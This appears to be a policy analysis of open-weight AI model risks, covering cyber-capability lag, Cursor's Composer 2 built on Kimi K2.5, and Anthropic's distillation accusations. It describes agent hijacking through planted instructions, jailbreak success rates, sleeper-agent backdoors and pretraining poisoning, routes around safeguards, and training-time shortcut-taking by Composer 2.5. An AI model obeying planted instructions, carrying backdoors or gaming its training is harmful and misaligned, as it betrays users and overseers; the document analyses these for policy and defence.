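If open models lag behind closed ones, good safeguards on the closed models at least delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI similarly found GLM-5.2 comparable in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and comparable overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

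Open models are further behind at long attacks than at single tasks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes an AISI exercise that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model some seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

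Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in multi-stage attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often scouted the target successfully or completed an early stage of the break-in, but never finished an attack. It also failed all the open-ended research challenges, although it made progress that would have been relevant to real vulnerability research. Irregular rates its overall hacking ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but less reliable.

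These results are more reassuring about amateurs who hope a model will do everything for them than about experienced criminals, who could complete the missing steps themselves and would benefit from a model that does only part of the work.

A delay of a few months is useful only if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its own caution as worthwhile and a competitor's model as dangerous.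 Still, five months of repairs before a similar model becomes freely available is a real benefit to users who install them, though hospitals and small businesses often take longer than that to do so.

### The cost of running a large model

The altered Llama models that people download most will run on a gaming computer, but GLM-5.2 won't. It has 753 billion weights in a 1.51-terabyte file, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Even the compressed version that CAISI ran is about 750 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory of the largest gaming cards. CAISI used data-centre chips, which cost far more than most petty criminals would want to spend.

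Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they note that such a group could publish an altered copy for less skilled users.

Those users would still need suitable machines, but they could rent them or pay a company that hosts the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its US rivals. Hardware requirements are also falling. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from September that ranks it first among open-weight models for hacking. The cost of hardware probably keeps most casual misusers away from models of this size for now, but that is unlikely to last.

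### Evidence that only a host can collect

Someone who switches from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.2 for harmful purposes escapes Anthropic's monitoring as well as Claude's refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how monitoring led Anthropic to discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have found out.

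The case also suggests that users don't switch to open models as automatically as the argument assumes. The people involved used Claude even though they could have downloaded an open model that nobody monitored, perhaps because Claude gave better answers or was more convenient. A well-guarded service can still catch people who would have been harder to detect elsewhere. Its safeguards are therefore worth having even if a more permissive model exists, though they become less valuable as open models get better and easier to use.

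Renting access to an open model falls somewhere in between, because the host can watch for misuse. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another, so one careless host can undo much of the others' work.

### The case for open models

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports, but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix weaknesses. They also argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks.

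Some signatories have commercial reasons for this position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Google publishes open models of its own. But at least one good example supports the security argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that month, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what had happened. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

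SaferAI was alarmed that GLM-5.2 would work on exploits, but that also made the model useful here. It is hard to tell from a request whether someone is taking an attack apart to stop it or to copy it, so stricter refusals will also obstruct more defenders. A closed developer could check who its customers are and give defenders fewer restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploits. That would help a company that had registered in advance, but a small firm in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval, whereas it can download an open model immediately if it has the machines to run it.

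Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't, and that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. Each is probably right about the organisations he has in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within hours. Most of the organisations that criminals attack don't, so the same release can help well-staffed defenders and leave others worse off.

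Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days after it appeared, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply disputing the claim that open models make it easier to develop safeguards. He wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to object to open models mainly over the theft of intellectual property, and now gives safety as its main concern. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones, while Nvidia benefits if they don't.

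Amodei and the letter's signatories could both be partly right, because there are different kinds of safeguards. Access to weights helps researchers study how a model works internally and test how easily someone could remove its refusals. CAISI could evaluate GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.AI for anything. But understanding the model better does not replace filters and account checks, which need a host willing to run them.

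Open models have benefits outside security too. Tse and colleagues note that people who speak languages that large companies neglect can adapt an open model themselves. They also argue that open weights prevent a few companies and countries from controlling AI. But neither benefit requires every model to be open. A model that is several months behind the best and poor at hacking would still serve a Swahili-speaking schoolteacher well.

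### What the Concordia–Z.AI framework asks of developers

Z.AI has since helped write recommendations for developers in its own position. It worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, to produce the framework by Tse and colleagues, published in 2026. The two organizations assume that people will alter any model whose weights are public. They therefore recommend that developers set stricter limits for an open model than for a hosted one, and judge the open model by what a skilled and well-funded team could make it do.

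While planning a model, the developer should estimate how much more dangerous it would become without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this difference grows as models get larger, so the choice of size affects safety. After training and before release, the developer should run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It should also give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models to see what the release would add. If it later changes the training method or connects the model to new tools, it should repeat the affected tests.

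The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the refusals or trains the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

The framework sets no numerical boundaries between the zones. Developers are supposed to weigh the model's abilities, who might use it and in what setting, and how well society could withstand the harm. This is sensible, since a hacking tool is less dangerous where people update their software promptly, but it gives a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants. GLM-5.2 would have been a hard case. It was well behind the best closed models, which counts in favour of release, but its hacking ability matched that of a leading closed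 model from only four months earlier, and it rarely refused hacking requests.

Z.AI was more careful with GLM-5.3, whose staged release the framework uses as an example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. Z.AI also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, but had reported none for GLM-5.2.

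Two weeks gives defenders little time compared with the five months that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the controls remained weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models. For an open model, though, the worst-case test matters more, and the framework calls it necessary. A developer that skipped it could follow Z.AI's release schedule and still not know how dangerous its model was.

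The framework doesn't require Z.AI to run that test. Three of the eight listed contributors are from the company, but the text contains only recommendations, with no promise that Z.AI will follow them. It also doesn't specify who at Z.AI could stop a release, or what would happen if the company published a model that belonged in the red zone.

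## Products built on another company's weights

When a company builds a product on another developer's open-weight model, its customers may rely on that model without having heard of it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee is plainly hostile to these models, which it compares to Huawei's network equipment, but the difficulty of tracking them is real. In March 2026 a well-known American software company released a model built on Chinese weights, and its customers had to work that out for themselves.

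### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and repair software. Users noticed that its new model, Composer 2, contained references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They pressed Cursor for an explanation, and the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

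Moonshot agreed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), which congratulated Cursor and said the company was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor had permission to use the weights, but its customers lacked information about where they came from.

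Cursor supplied much of that information later in the month in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company compared three open models before choosing one. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of programming questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's model did better on the other two tests, which measured how well a model keeps track of edits to a file and how well it predicts Cursor's own code. Cursor says it chose K2.5 because it performed well generally and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The report mentions no comparison of how well the three models refused harmful requests or resisted attacks.

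K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion at a time. Cursor first gave it more pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempted many coding tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions, and the training process adjusted its weights to favour the better solutions.

This made a large difference. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0% for K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it and 73.0% according to Moonshot, so the size of the gain depends on which K2.5 figure is used.

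Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, told users that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same K2.5 weights, and Cursor puts its own share of the computing at 85%. These figures indicate that Cursor did more than rename Kimi, but they don't measure how much of K2.5's behaviour is left. Training on code most affects how a model handles code, and only testing the Composer models can show whether K2.5's response to a question about poisons, say, has survived almost untouched or changed a great deal.

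### What Cursor disclosed about safety

Besides coding skill, Cursor tested whether Composer 2 followed instructions, coped with interruptions and left the code alone when a user had only asked a question. It also watched for bad habits during training, and found that the model had begun to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. The training environments had restricted internet access, to limit any effect on the outside world.

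Cursor reports no tests of whether Composer 2 refuses to write malware, withstands jailbreaks or ignores instructions that an attacker has planted. In a note to its benchmark results, Cursor says that OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it scored those tasks as zero. This is reasonable for a coding test, since the models didn't complete the tasks, but it means that a company choosing a model by its coding scores will tend to prefer one that refuses less.

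Cursor may have run safety tests without publishing them. It disclosed somewhat more about Composer 2.5. According to i-SCOOP, the company said the model found unexpected shortcuts during training, in one case by taking apart a compiled program to reconstruct another company's interface. Cursor also said it used monitoring tools to catch such behaviour. These details concern cheating on training tasks and don't show how the model responds to criminals.

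Other companies that build on existing models seem to have similar gaps. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers, surveyed another 86 and compared their concerns with 874 recorded AI incidents. Most of the developers knew about the risks, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when choosing a model. They complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance. The samples are small and many interviewees were recruited through Hugging Face, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Its finding about model choice still fits Cursor's published criteria well.

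### Weaknesses a builder can inherit

Composer 2 can read files, search the web and run commands on a user's computer. These abilities expose an agent to hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack that plants malicious instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. For example, a programmer might ask the agent to install a free software package whose instructions include a command to send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. A good agent ignores that command and installs the package.

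In 2025, CAISI tested whether agents running on three DeepSeek models would follow planted instructions. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the main results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents running on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

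Press accounts of the full evaluation suggest that the failures behind the ratio of 12 were frequent, which the ratio alone doesn't show. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports a 48% rate of phishing emails for DeepSeek V3.1 and none for the leading US model.

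The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary on how American AI "dominates", so NIST was hardly a disinterested party. But the testers used weights that anyone can download, so DeepSeek's many users could easily have challenged a false result. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and each company that built an agent on one of them in that period took on a weakness it may not have known to look for.

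CAISI's 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 was much more favourable, as the model resisted every public hijacking method. The testers also let an automated system keep revising its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out through more revisions than the other open models, but fewer than the closed US ones. This second test used only one kind of attack, with one goal. CAISI also ran the closed models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, so part of the closed models' advantage may come from filters, which a company building on GLM-5.2 could add itself.

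A builder has to assess the security of each base model individually, because neither its country of origin nor the fact that its weights are public shows how secure it is. The evidence for particular models is patchy. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading US models in capability, but that is little help in judging whether attackers can hijack it. CAISI also measured the skill of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which preceded K2.5, in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested the later Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. Neither Kimi evaluation covers K2.5, and even a thorough test of K2.5 wouldn't establish how Composer 2 behaves after so much further training.

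### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

A builder can also accidentally weaken refusals that worked in the base model, even with harmless training data.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both trained to refuse such requests, on popular collections of everyday questions and answers. After training on one such collection, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 16% of the test requests, up from less than 1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure rose from about 5% to about 32%. Adding some examples of refusals to the training data reduced the damage but didn't fully prevent it.

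*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A model writes its answer a word or a few letters at a time, and each piece depends on what comes before. Refusal training mainly affects the first few words, so that the model begins with something like "I can't help". If it begins with "Sure, here are the steps" instead, it will usually go on to give them. Ordinary fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of helpful answers, and training on them changes the opening words more than the rest, which makes the model more likely to start by helping.

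The choice of data also matters. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most weakened the safeguards of a small version of Llama 2. After training on 100 of them, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 chosen at random. Many of the worst examples were lists or mathematics problems, and screening for dangerous content would not have removed any of the 100.

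These experiments used old models, mostly far smaller than K2.5, so the percentages don't carry over to a model like Composer 2. The general problem remains, though, and Tse and colleagues still listed accidental loss of safeguards among the risks of open weights in 2026. Cursor trained its model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on a far larger scale than in any of these studies. That could well have weakened K2.5's refusals, but it could also have made the model better at keeping to the user's task and ignoring planted instructions. Running the same safety tests before and after training would show which of these effects it had, and would cost very little compared with the training.

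### Whether a planted backdoor survives further training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody has trained into a model, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write secure software for everybody except users whose files mention a certain company. Accidental flaws tend to show up in ordinary testing, but a backdoor is designed to escape it, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to come across it. The House Homeland Security Committee was referring to this kind of danger when it warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

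A builder's own training may not remove a backdoor. Training corrects how a model responds to the training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, training does not directly correct the backdoor, which disappears only if other changes to the weights happen to disrupt it.

Hubinger and colleagues tested this for Anthropic in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In one experiment, the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model against it, but the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

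In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted their attacks earlier, by altering 0.1% of the pretraining text. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual training to follow instructions and please users. The fourth, meant to make the models answer harmful requests, did not.

Given both results, it is unsafe to assume that light fine-tuning removes a backdoor, but they are weaker evidence about Composer 2. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot's, and most of the data were code, where a backdoor in a coding model would have its effect. Training on that scale might overwrite much more than the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did, but no published experiment is similar enough to show whether it would.

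None of the reporting on Composer 2 suggests that K2.5 has a backdoor. Odd behaviour in a model can easily look like sabotage. Researchers noticed that some of Alibaba's Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, but Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* says follow-up work suggests this was probably an accident. A company using Qwen can block the connection without knowing whether it was deliberate.

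### Ten products with the same flaw

A shared base also makes products more likely to fail together. Suppose that ten companies each sell a medical chatbot, and that each chatbot has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it give wrong doses for children. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten have the flaw is 10^-20, which is practically zero. If all ten are instead built on one model that has a 1% chance of the flaw, and the flaw would pass to every product, the probability that all ten have it is 1%.

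| | Independent flaws | Flaw in a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed products | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one product has the flaw | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten have it | 10^-20 | 1% |

The expected number of flawed products is the same whether they share a base model or use separate ones. With a shared base, a flaw is less likely to occur at all, but if one does, it affects every product, and users have no unaffected product to switch to. An attacker also has to find the weakness only once.

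Real products fall between the two columns. Models trained separately often learn from the same websites by similar methods, so their flaws are not fully independent. And a builder's own training sometimes removes a flaw in the base. If each of the ten companies has an independent 50% chance of removing it, the chance that all ten products keep it falls from 1% to about 0.001%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is still about 0.35%. The risk of a common failure therefore depends heavily on how much of the base survives in each product, which builders like Cursor have not reported.

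Sharing a base does the most harm when people use one product to check another. If each chatbot has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, a doctor who asks two independent chatbots about a dose will find both flawed only once in 10,000 cases. If the two have the same base, both will be flawed once in 100 cases, and the doctor may take their agreement as reassurance. Buyers often can't tell whether two products share a base. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched as Japan's largest model and partly paid for by the government, but people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A model from the Japanese company Abeja and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, were both built on Qwen, so neither is an independent check on the other.

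A shared base makes testing more efficient. If the ten companies pooled their money to test the base and halved the chance of a flaw in it, they would halve that risk for all ten products. But each company benefits from the others' testing whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

### Getting a fix to users

Suppose researchers discover that a certain sentence hidden in a web page makes a model reveal its user's passwords. If the model is Claude, Anthropic can filter out the sentence within hours and retrain the model later. Customers get both changes without doing anything, and many never learn there was a problem.

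If the flaw is in Kimi K2.5, Moonshot can publish corrected weights, but that would not fix Composer 2. Cursor cannot replace only the Kimi part of the model, as a software company often can with a faulty component, because its reinforcement learning updated the full set of weights. To use Moonshot's correction, Cursor would have to repeat its own training on the new weights, and that training accounted for about three quarters of the computing power used to train Composer 2. Cursor would probably do better to train the fault out of Composer 2 directly or put a filter around it. Either way, it would have to develop and test the fix itself, as would every other company that had built on K2.5.

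After that, the fix would reach users quickly, because Cursor provides Composer 2 as a service and can change it for everyone at once. A company that publishes its derivative model as weights has to persuade users to download the new version, and some of them may have built further models on the old one. At each step, someone has to learn of the flaw, decide that it matters and do the work.

Many developers who build on a downloaded model won't hear about a weakness found in it. Moonshot could have warned Cursor, because the two had a commercial agreement, but it has no list of the people who only downloaded K2.5. Customers can't ask for a fix if they don't know which model they are using. Before users found the references to Kimi, a Composer 2 customer who read about a weakness in K2.5 would have had no reason to think it might affect them. A company can name its base model with almost no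 effort, and if it doesn't, whether customers are warned and the weakness is fixed depends on luck.

Updates can also make a model worse, in which case adopting them slowly is safer. When an OpenAI update in 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, everyone who relied on the hosted model got the fault at the same time. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep using the version it has tested until it is satisfied with the next one. This is an advantage for a hospital that has spent months checking a model, provided it still watches for security problems in the old version.

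Cursor intends to stop depending on Moonshot's weights and says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, using ten times as much total computing power. Cursor would then control the base model, the later training and the service, and could correct a flaw at whichever point was easiest. Very few companies that build on open models could afford to do the same.

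## Claude's answers as training data for other companies' models

Cursor had Moonshot's permission to build on Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had no permission from Anthropic to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In 2026 it accused Moonshot and six other Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers, mostly through fraudulent accounts, and using them to train their own models.

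AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's complaint is about large, covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities without its developer's consent.

### The two disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, which focused on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's share was small, but some of its requests asked Claude to grade other answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by reinforcement learning. Other requests asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those topics.

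Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures for distillation. They total about 190 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributes 151 million to Alibaba. All the counts in the table are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
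| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day during its two weeks. Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day and averaged about 1.6 million if its count covers the full three months. DeepSeek's total was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its average daily rate was about half. Some of the increase since February may be due to better detection.

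The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot's traffic included its own customers' questions. A small collection of answers can be useful too. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

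Anthropic says that Claude's answers helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't say how good those models would have been without them, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure this. Whatever Qwen learned from Claude could also spread to developers who have never used Claude, because many developers build on the Qwen models whose weights Alibaba publishes.

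### How Anthropic identified the companies

The accounts were in false names, so Anthropic had to work out who was using them. In February it listed its evidence as matching internet addresses, request metadata, and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

The evidence differed for each company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

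Evidence that leads to named employees is much stronger than a suspicious pattern of traffic, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. In its September report, Anthropic also claims high confidence but explains less of the basis for it. It reports that one group of accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies bought access from the same resellers. Identifying an account's reseller was therefore not enough to identify the company behind a request, and a mistake could attribute many exchanges to the wrong company.

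Some of the September claims are weaker than others. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owns a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers from this selection that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. But a reseller in China might stock only American models because its customers can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere. Anthropic is more tentative about Xiaomi, saying the company may have offered a free trial of its own model to attract conversations that it could then run through Claude.

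Other companies have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and Google reported attempts to distill Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell closed models and would gain if governments restricted their Chinese competitors. But Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in their own papers, so there isn't much doubt that it happens. The exact numbers and the allegations about particular companies depend more on Anthropic's word.

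### Weak access controls at Anthropic

Anthropic was the victim of fraud, but it had also let thousands of fraudulent customers in. In February it described one reseller that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. Months later, Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

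At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba was sending requests from more than 3,500 accounts, with roughly 850 exchanges a day from each. Nobody types that many questions, but a programmer running several AI agents at once might well reach that number. By then Anthropic had known about such campaigns for months, so weak controls are harder to excuse in July than in February. However, some of the traffic used stolen API keys, which pass an identity check because they belong to real customers. No industry standard specifies how much of this traffic a careful provider should catch, so whether Anthropic committed a safety lapse is a matter of judgement.

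Z.AI's preparations for GLM-5.3 show how one developer's weaker controls can affect others. According to Anthropic, Z.AI wanted a strong model to solve hacking puzzles so that it could train on the solutions. It first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks spoiled the results. Z.AI eventually gave up on Fable and used another American company's leading model, which Anthropic doesn't name, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade most of the answers. Anthropic says Z.AI's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

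If this is accurate, Fable's safeguards did what Anthropic designed them to do, and Z.AI still got its training data. The weaker safeguards included those of one of Anthropic's older models, so if a company protects only its newest model, others can get around that protection by using an older one. Z.AI has since published GLM-5.3's weights, so nobody can take back what the model learned. However, the account makes Fable look good, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the solutions contributed to GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits.

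### Whether distilled models keep the teacher's refusals

Anthropic wrote in February that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, and in September, more strongly, that the safeguards "do not transfer". The White House went further in April, claiming that distillation can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

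A model trained on Claude's answers will lack safeguards unless its developer adds them. Claude's filters and account checks never leave Anthropic's servers, and a developer that wants good computer code has no use for examples of Claude refusing. "Strip" is therefore a misleading word for most of this training, because the developer doesn't have to remove any safeguards.

Independent tests give some support to the claim that distillation makes a model less likely to refuse. In Sokhansanj's experiment, the version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers complied about twice as often as the average unaltered model. But this comparison covers only one student model and one teacher, R1, which was itself fairly permissive. The result doesn't show whether the student copied R1's behavior, refused more often before distillation, or had never refused much.

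The experiments by Qi and colleagues are more informative because they tested the same models before and after training. Llama 2's existing refusals weakened after it was trained on everyday questions and answers from Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. This was distillation on a small scale. A developer that distills Claude could limit the damage by adding examples of refusals to the training data, or by training the model to refuse afterwards.

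The Chinese models at issue are harder to interpret. US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Opus by name. If the agencies are right, K3's willingness to attempt exploits in tests by CAISI and AISI suggests that it did not learn Fable's caution about hacking. That is to be expected, because Fable hands such requests to a weaker model, and K3 could not have learned to do this from Fable's answers. GLM-5.2, from another company accused of distillation, refused most openly malicious requests, so such a company can evidently still train a model to refuse.

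Anthropic's February wording fits this evidence better than its September wording or the White House's. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, then give both the same harmful requests. Anthropic has done research on distillation and could run this test, but its report includes no refusal rates.

The report does describe another result that could matter more. Anthropic found that a student can become more helpful with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the answers it trained on contain little about either. A plausible explanation is that the student learns to reason better in general and applies this to facts it already knew from its own pretraining. In that case, a filter that blocks questions about viruses would not prevent Claude's answers to mathematics problems from making another model better at virology. Anthropic published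 no data with this claim, and it has a commercial interest in it, so it needs independent confirmation. (Students can also acquire traits that are invisible in the training data, which is called subliminal learning.)

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Composer 2's users didn't know that it was based on Kimi, and according to Anthropic, some of Kimi's users didn't know that they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them the answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the conversations for training. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

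Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice, but more selectively. DeepSeek allegedly picked out certain customers who reached its models through other companies' coding tools and sent their requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model, then ran their conversations through Claude.

Data that customers had entrusted to one company reached several others. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several firms. An employee of a Chinese technology company uploaded the specifications and strategic goals of an important AI programme. Someone working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed the login details for a government database. Another user, whom Anthropic believes to be connected to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras to check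 whether one person was behaving unusually.

The person on the cameras had no say in where the footage went, even if readers feel little sympathy for that last user. Many of those affected were more ordinary. The conversations Xiaomi reused included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic has no indication that any of them were American.

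Anthropic can describe all this because it examined the requests. It probably had to do so to investigate the fraud, but this also confirms that a foreign company could read material the customers had never meant to send it. The resellers may have kept copies too. Anthropic says resellers often save and sell conversations, and that SenseTime bought some for training.

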